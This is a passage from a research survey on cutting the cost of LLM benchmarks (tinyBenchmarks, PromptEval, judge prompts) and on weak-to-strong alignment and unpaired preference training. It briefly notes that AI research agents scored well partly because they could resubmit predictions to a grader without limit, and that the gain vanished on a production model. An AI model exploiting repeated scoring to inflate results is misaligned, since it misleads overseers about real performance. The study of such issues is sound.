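| gp-IRT | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 2.3 | 2.8 |

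The regression fails badly because it was trained only on weak models' results, which pulls its predictions towards their scores. The IRT methods also get worse, but far less. With stronger models, gp-IRT loses its advantage and does slightly worse than a plain average.

The mixing formula helps explain this. Suppose the bias measured on past models was 0.02, but the p-IRT estimate for a much stronger model is off by 0.08. The best weight on the observed score would be 0.93. The formula uses the past bias and gives 0.44, so 4.4 percentage points of the bias remain in the final estimate.

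AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method to beat the plain average in both settings. It adjusts the average of the observed answers, using past models' results to estimate whether the sampled questions were easier or harder than the rest. If its predictions are too low by the same amount on sampled and unsampled questions, the error cancels. The gain is small and almost disappears with 200 questions and stronger models.

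Among similar models, gp-IRT with 100 questions had the same error, 2.1 points, as a plain average over 200. Most of the 140-fold saving therefore comes from sampling, and IRT contributes roughly a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues state that no method beats a random sample of twice the size, but in their own averaged results, the regression with 50 questions had a smaller error than a plain average over 100.

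These results are compatible with the test in tinyBenchmarks that split models by date. For MMLU, the recent models in that test came out within three weeks of one another, directly after the models used for fitting. That is a much smaller shift than the one between the weakest half and the strongest 30%. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors, as could models that fail easy questions but answer hard ones correctly. They recommend refitting the method regularly on newer models.

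The by-date result therefore supports using the method on models similar to those already tested. It gives little reason to trust the method on a model much better than all its predecessors, where an accurate score is often most valuable.

### Responses in 2026

Researchers have since tried to improve the predictions and determine whether choosing questions is worthwhile. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) kept the tinyBenchmarks questions but replaced the final estimate with a regression that can also use pairs of answers, which made the predictions more accurate. Their own method picks questions that are informative about the total score and don't duplicate one another. It was even more accurate when they had full results from at least 30 past models. With fewer models, the broad selection in tinyBenchmarks gave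 smaller errors.

Bowyer and colleagues mainly consider a developer comparing versions of a model during training, where the new models do resemble the old ones. They advise against using their question sets on much better or worse models, which might pass or fail every question. For stronger models, they too found the AIPW approach best.

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that the choice of questions hardly matters. Its method picks each question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the final score, and stops when that uncertainty is small enough. The tests used the ten best models on each benchmark, with the next-best 20% removed to create a gap below them. Choosing questions this way clearly beat random sampling when past models' results distinguished almost every question from every other.

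When many questions had identical records, the method switched to random sampling. With right-or-wrong scores, this happened on three of the seven benchmarks, even for similar models. Results improved when the researchers used the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which contains more information but is not always available to an outside tester. Choosing questions carefully therefore helps if the records of past models are detailed enough, so the findings limit the criticism by Zhang and colleagues but do not refute it.

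Two later comparisons are less favourable to tinyBenchmarks. *Zipbench* (2026) built small benchmarks using the weaker three quarters of a set of models and tested them on the stronger quarter. The average error was 3.9 points for tinyBenchmarks and 3.2 for the paper's own method. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the questions. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.65 points for tinyBenchmarks and 3.47 for plain random sampling.

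Ling and colleagues also explain why random sampling occasionally produces large errors. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a sample that happens to be too easy inflates all their scores, and testing more models doesn't average this error away. To correct for this, they run a few cheap models on a pool of questions, draw many random samples from the pool, and keep the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This reduced the average error on text benchmarks to 2.92 points.

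IRT's accuracy also depends on which answers from past models are available. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which different models had answered different questions. On 18 HELM tasks, IRT's average error was about 34 points with either one or eight questions per task, while a plain average's error fell from 29 points with one question to 9 with eight. tinyBenchmarks was designed for a complete table in which every past model has answered every question, and such tables are harder to obtain for new or expensive tests.

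The benchmarks that Maia Polo and colleagues tested in 2024 no longer separate the leading models, though the 100-question versions are still useful for evaluating small models and following early training. Developers now most need shorter versions of harder tests, including those in which a model works as an agent over many steps. On the ten agent benchmarks in the comparison by Ling and colleagues, tinyBenchmarks had an average error of 6.27 points, compared with 6.14 for random sampling.

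### PromptEval and the effect of wording

A benchmark score also depends on the prompt template, which is the wording and layout around each question. Changing a colon or a line break can change a model's answers. A score from one template is therefore only one of a range of possible scores, even if the model answers every question.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole range of a model's scores across prompt templates. Running 100 templates on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval needs about 2% of that, as many as two ordinary runs with a single template.

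The method uses IRT with templates in the role of test-takers. In its basic form, the probability that a model answers question $j$ correctly with template $i$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\theta_i-\beta_j)]},$$

where $\theta_i$ is how well the template works for the model and $\beta_j$ is the question's difficulty. The researchers spread the tests so that each template and each question comes up about equally often. They then fit the formula, fill in the missing answers and compute a score for every template. A more accurate version predicts $\theta_i$ from the template's text, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

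The result is a distribution of scores, and developers can choose the quantile relevant to their use. The median describes typical performance. The 5th percentile is closer to what a user with no skill at writing prompts might get, and the 95th is closer to what an expert could achieve.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Wasserstein distance between the true and estimated distributions, which here is the average gap between the two sets of scores after sorting each. If three templates have true scores of 60, 70 and 80 and estimated scores of 62, 69 and 77, the distance is 2 points. On all three benchmark collections they tested, PromptEval had smaller errors than averaging each template's few observed answers. The middle of the distribution was easy to estimate, but the extremes usually needed more data.

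Maia Polo and colleagues also tested how much wording matters by running 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates each. Overall scores were fairly stable, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. But within a single subject, scores from the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. No template was consistently good across models, so testers can't solve the problem by agreeing on the best one.

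PromptEval estimates scores only for the templates it is given, so someone still has to decide which ones represent real use. The basic formula also assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder in the same way. A template that helps with arithmetic but hurts on history would violate this. The estimates include the observed answers unchanged, but at a budget of 2% most of each score comes from the formula.

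### Judges, scaling and routing

The wording of a judge's instructions can also change how models rank. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Maia Polo and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, 100 differently worded instructions for comparing the answers of four similar models, and the ranking changed in 36% of cases. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), by Maia Polo, Yurochkin, Sun and their co-authors, treats human and LLM ratings as reflecting a shared latent preference. It models the judge's systematic departures from that preference, such as rating longer answers more highly, so that testers can correct for them.

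Sloth, a 2024 method by Maia Polo, Yurochkin, Sun and others, predicts a model's scores on several benchmarks before the model exists. It estimates a few latent skills from the model's size and amount of training data, and allows for differences in how efficiently model families turn computing power into skill.

More recently, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) analyzed a table of 84 leading models and 133 benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Just two hidden factors explained over 90% of the variation in scores where the data were complete. Their method predicted a newly released model's other scores from five known ones, with a median error of 4.83 points. That is accurate enough to help decide which tests to run, but not to replace a test that a decision depends on.

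In *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Yurochkin, Sun and their co-authors also used benchmark records to train a simple predictor of whether each model would answer a given question correctly. They then used the predictions to pick a model for a new task.

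## Aligning language models with weak or unpaired feedback

Alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend, requires something similar to the answer key that comes with most benchmarks. Developers have mainly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, they may be unable to judge whether the code is safe to run or even does what they asked. People will have to supervise models much more capable than themselves, a problem OpenAI named superalignment.

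In 2023 there was no superhuman language model to experiment on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used an analogy in which a small model plays the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, a step known as weak training. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

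$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

Student models outperformed their weaker supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the performance gap with the weakest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. But on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment work, weak training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

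Burns and colleagues also note that their experiment may be too easy, for two reasons. The strong models were trained on a lot of human-level text, so the relevant knowledge was easy to elicit, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. Future models may also be very good at imitating human judgments, including mistaken ones.

### Right concept, wrong answers

Yurochkin and Sun's group modeled the problem statistically. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) treats the strong model as a mixture of latent concepts, such as personas. Given a question $x$, the strong model uses concept $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$ and answers with $\beta_k^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The weak model always uses the desired concept, $k^*$, but does so poorly, with coefficients $\beta^w$ instead of $\beta_{k^*}$.

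In their running example, the desired concept is talking like a pirate. They told Falcon-7B, a small model, to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in a pirate's voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A stronger model can name the right actor but doesn't talk like a pirate by default. The aim is to get the stronger model to do both.

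Weak training pulls the strong model towards the weak model's answers, while regularization, or simply stopping early, holds it near where it started. On average, the result is a weighted average of the two models. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on the weak model, $b_w^2$ and $b_s^2$ the squared biases of the weak and strong models, and $o=\beta_{k^*}^\top\beta^w$ the overlap between the weak model and the target. Up to a constant factor, the expected error is at least

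$$\gamma^2b_w^2+(1-\gamma)^2b_s^2+\gamma(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha_{k^*})(1-o).$$

Suppose there are two equally likely concepts, the overlap is 0.8, and the squared biases are 0.4 for the weak model and 0.5 for the strong one. Copying the weak model completely ($\gamma=1$) gives a bound of 0.4, and leaving the strong model unchanged ($\gamma=0$) gives 0.5. The lowest bound that any amount of regularization can reach is 0.247, at $\gamma=0.56$. More weak labels don't reduce it further, because both models are wrong and their errors don't cancel.

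The same thing happened with real models. GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct". After fine-tuning on Falcon's pirate-style answers, it said, in pirate style, that it would instruct the user to find rhymes, but it listed none.

### How label refinement works

Somerstep and colleagues proposed having the strong model rewrite the weak model's answers before training on them. Their main version has three steps:

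1. Put a few of the weak model's question-and-answer pairs into a prompt, followed by a new question.
2. Have the strong model answer the new question, and repeat this for the rest of the training questions.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers, without the examples in the prompt.

The examples show the strong model which concept to use, but the facts come from its own knowledge. With Falcon's answers as examples, GPT-3.5 answered the Billy the Kid question in the voice of a pirate and named Paul Newman.

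The strong model doesn't know that the examples contain mistakes, so it could infer the wrong concept from them. The error bound shows when this risk becomes small. With $n$ refined answers, $m$ examples in each prompt and $d$ features per question, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}e^{-m\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{o^2}{36\sigma^2}.$$

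The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data. The second comes from uncertainty about the concept, and it shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. With two equally likely concepts, a noise variance of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.8 between the teacher and the target, the second term is 0.17 with five examples and 0.0008 with twenty. If the overlap is 0.4, the term is still 0.17 with twenty examples. Halving the overlap therefore quadruples the number of examples needed to reduce the second term to the same value.

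The proof relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the strong model already contains the desired concept, so refinement can only bring out knowledge it already has. The second is that the weak model's answers have no overlap with any undesired concept. If the weak model's mistakes resemble some other concept, they could mislead the strong model.

### Experiments with personas, biographies and mathematics

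For the persona experiment, Somerstep and colleagues collected pirate answers from four small models and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then graded the results from 1 to 10 for content and style on the 100-question versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o-mini with Llama-2-7B as its teacher.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
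|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Stand-in for the auxiliary loss | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

In bootstrapping, the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. This transferred the pirate persona best but badly damaged the content. The auxiliary loss needs access to a model's weights, which OpenAI doesn't release, so as a stand-in the researchers trained on two answers to each question, one from the weak model and one from the strong model. This kept the content but lost most of the persona. The stand-in is crude, so its result is weak evidence of how the real auxiliary loss would perform. Refinement clearly has the best balance of style and content in the table, but it depended on the teacher. With Falcon, its style scores fell to 5.70 and 4.10.

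In a second form of refinement, the strong model describes the common style of the weak answers in one sentence and then follows that description. This raised the style scores, but it backfired in an experiment on the representation of women, where the weak answers were biographies of famous women with factual errors inserted. Because the errors misstated the women's achievements, the strong model inferred toxic values from them. The theory assumes that the teacher does not mislead the strong model in this way.

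The researchers therefore asked the strong model only to improve each biography, not to infer its purpose. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 8.97 out of 10 for accuracy before training, 7.80 after weak training and 9.03 after training on the improved biographies. The share of its stories about women in male-dominated jobs rose from 71% to 96%.

Mathematics is a harder test because there is no surface style to copy. The weak teachers were three small models already trained on correct solutions. Weak training with any of the three failed to improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either grade-school or competition problems, and often made it substantially worse. Refinement improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement did better than weak training but improved only slightly on the original model. A weak teacher may add little when the student can already find an approach to the problems.

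### Refinement also leaves an error

A year later, in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, the group (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proved that refinement is not the best possible method under broader assumptions. Under those assumptions, both weak training and refinement are inconsistent, meaning they don't converge to the right answer even with unlimited training data.

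The 2024 paper covered only linear regressions with one desired concept, and assumed that the weak model's answers had no overlap with other concepts. The 2025 paper covers a wider family of models, including those that generate text word by word. Its target can be a blend of concepts whose proportions depend on the question. The weak model can also carry out a concept differently from how the strong model assumes it will, since the strong model has no exact information about the weak model's biases.

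Under these assumptions, a refined answer comes from concept $k$ with probability

$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k'),$$

where $q(k'\mid x)$ is the correct proportion of concept $k'$ and $P(k\mid x,k')$ is the probability that the strong model infers $k$ from examples of $k'$. If it mistakes pirate examples for ordinary ones 10% of the time, 10% of the refined answers will be ordinary, however many it writes. The two papers are compatible on this point. In the 2024 bound, too, the concept error shrinks only with more examples per prompt, and the 2025 analysis keeps that number fixed.

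Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge. It separates each model's answers into concepts, matches each of the weak model's concepts to the nearest one from the strong model, and combines the weak model's proportions with the strong model's way of carrying out each concept. In a persona test with GPT-4o-mini, a simplified version transferred the pirate voice with no loss of accuracy.

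That test was unusually easy because the researchers assumed that the base model had one desirable and one undesirable persona, which a standard clustering algorithm can tell apart. Nobody knows how to divide a model's mathematical reasoning into such clusters, and the authors say the procedure may be impractical for such tasks. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with answers written by GPT-4o than with refined ones. The procedure may also need enormous amounts of data. In one of the regression examples, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many samples. The procedure is useful mainly as proof that better methods are possible.

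### Theories in which weak training works

Other researchers have proved that weak training can be enough. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), assume that the student treats similar inputs alike, so correct labels nearby can outweigh scattered mistakes. Wu and Sahai (2024) proved it for a statistical model where the numbers of features and classes grow together.

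Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) showed that the student's gain over its teacher is at least about as large as the misfit, which is how much their predictions still differ after training. If the teacher's squared error is 0.40 and the misfit is 0.15, the student's error is at most about 0.25. Their proof requires the set of available students to be convex, meaning that any average of two students is also in the set. This is usually false for neural-network classifiers. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed this requirement and proved, in a regression example, that a large enough student outperforms its teacher on average.

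These theories conflict with the one from Yurochkin and Sun's group mainly over whether a student can copy its teacher's mistakes. In the 2024 regression model, the student can copy them perfectly, so there is no misfit and no gain from it. In the misfit theories, the student improves because it can't reproduce some of the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found evidence for both views. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose, then fell as it learned the errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise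 concludes from its error bounds that developers should avoid training too long on weak labels.

### Beating the teacher or beating the untrained model

The two sides also define success differently. Burns, Xu and their colleagues require the student to beat its teacher, while Somerstep and colleagues require it to beat the strong model as it was before any weak feedback. In the earlier example, a student that scored 75 recovered half the gap between 60 and 90. If the strong model scored 80 before weak training, the training made it worse, but the result still counts as a success when measured by the gap recovered.

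I think the stricter test is the right one for a developer, who could otherwise leave the model as it is. But Somerstep and colleagues go too far when they write that Burns and colleagues made no comparison with a strong model that had not been fine-tuned. Burns and colleagues prompted such models on seven of the language tasks, and found that prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but much better for the largest.

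The choice of strong model probably explains part of the disagreement. Burns and colleagues used base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so they can learn the task even from flawed labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini already follow instructions well, so training on weak labels is more likely to make them worse.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used weak labels to train classifiers that select text to remove from a model's training data. A strong classifier that judged individual tokens (words or parts of words) outperformed its weak teacher, but one that judged whole documents was consistently worse than its teacher. Whether training on weak labels works can therefore depend on the form of the labels, even within one project.

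*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested earlier methods on newer open models. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 4-billion-parameter one to judge chat answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four methods, including weak training, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents, given five days and about $18,000 of computing, then found a method that recovered 97%.

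Several of the agents' methods combined weak labels with the strong model's knowledge, as refinement does. One recovered 78% by estimating where the weak teacher tended to be wrong and using the strong model's judgments to correct the labels. But another recovered 68% using only the teacher's labels and confidence, by training first on the labels with the highest confidence. This is some evidence for weak training, if developers do it carefully.

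The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, which would be impossible on a task without known answers. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate model on examples with known answers to predict which weak labels are reliable, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be most reliable. The known answers can come from a different kind of task, so people could supply them for questions they can judge.

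### Learning from unpaired preferences

Yurochkin and Sun also contributed to *Aligners* (2024), which uses a separate model to correct the main model's answers and leaves the main model unchanged. In another project, Yurochkin and a group at IBM worked on feedback that is incomplete rather than weak. Popular methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) need paired data, meaning a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. Companies often have only unpaired data, such as good and bad answers to different questions.

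Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, introduced a method called AOT that works with either kind. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a reward, as DPO does:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. AOT trains the model to make the rewards of good answers stochastically dominate those of bad answers. This means that the lowest reward among good answers should be higher than the lowest among bad answers, the median higher than the median, and so on at every rank.

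To train the model, AOT sorts the $n$ good rewards and the $n$ bad rewards in each batch, matches them by rank and minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(u^{(i)}-v^{(i)}\big),$$

where $u^{(i)}$ and $v^{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest good and bad rewards. The penalty $h$ is large when the bad reward is higher. This is an optimal transport problem, and because rewards are single numbers and $h$ is convex, matching by rank is the cheapest plan. Sorting therefore solves it exactly and quickly.

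Suppose the good answers have rewards of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, and the bad ones 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. After sorting, each good reward is 0.1 above the bad reward of the same rank, so the good answers dominate. But if the answers were paired in their original order, the bad answer would have the higher reward in two of the three pairs. Dominance describes the two sets as a whole and doesn't guarantee that the model prefers the better answer to any particular question.

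In the main experiment, Melnyk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Merlinite-7B on over 60,000 preference pairs. The original model scored 17.1% on AlpacaEval. Fine-tuning with DPO raised the score to 27.4%, and fine-tuning with KTO, an existing method for unpaired data, raised it to 24.9%. The unpaired version of AOT reached 31.3% and the paired version 29.9%. On six other benchmarks, AOT performed about as well as the other methods, though KTO scored two points higher than unpaired AOT on grade-school mathematics.

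The 31.3% comes from a paired dataset with the pairing ignored. This allows a fair comparison with DPO, but the data is easier than most real unpaired data, where the good and bad answers may be about different subjects. The model could then raise the rewards of answers about one subject rather than of better answers. AOT also relies on the labels being correct, so it does not protect against a weak or mistaken supervisor. *PLOT* (2026) has since applied optimal transport to preferences over individual tokens, with a loss that accounts for their meanings.
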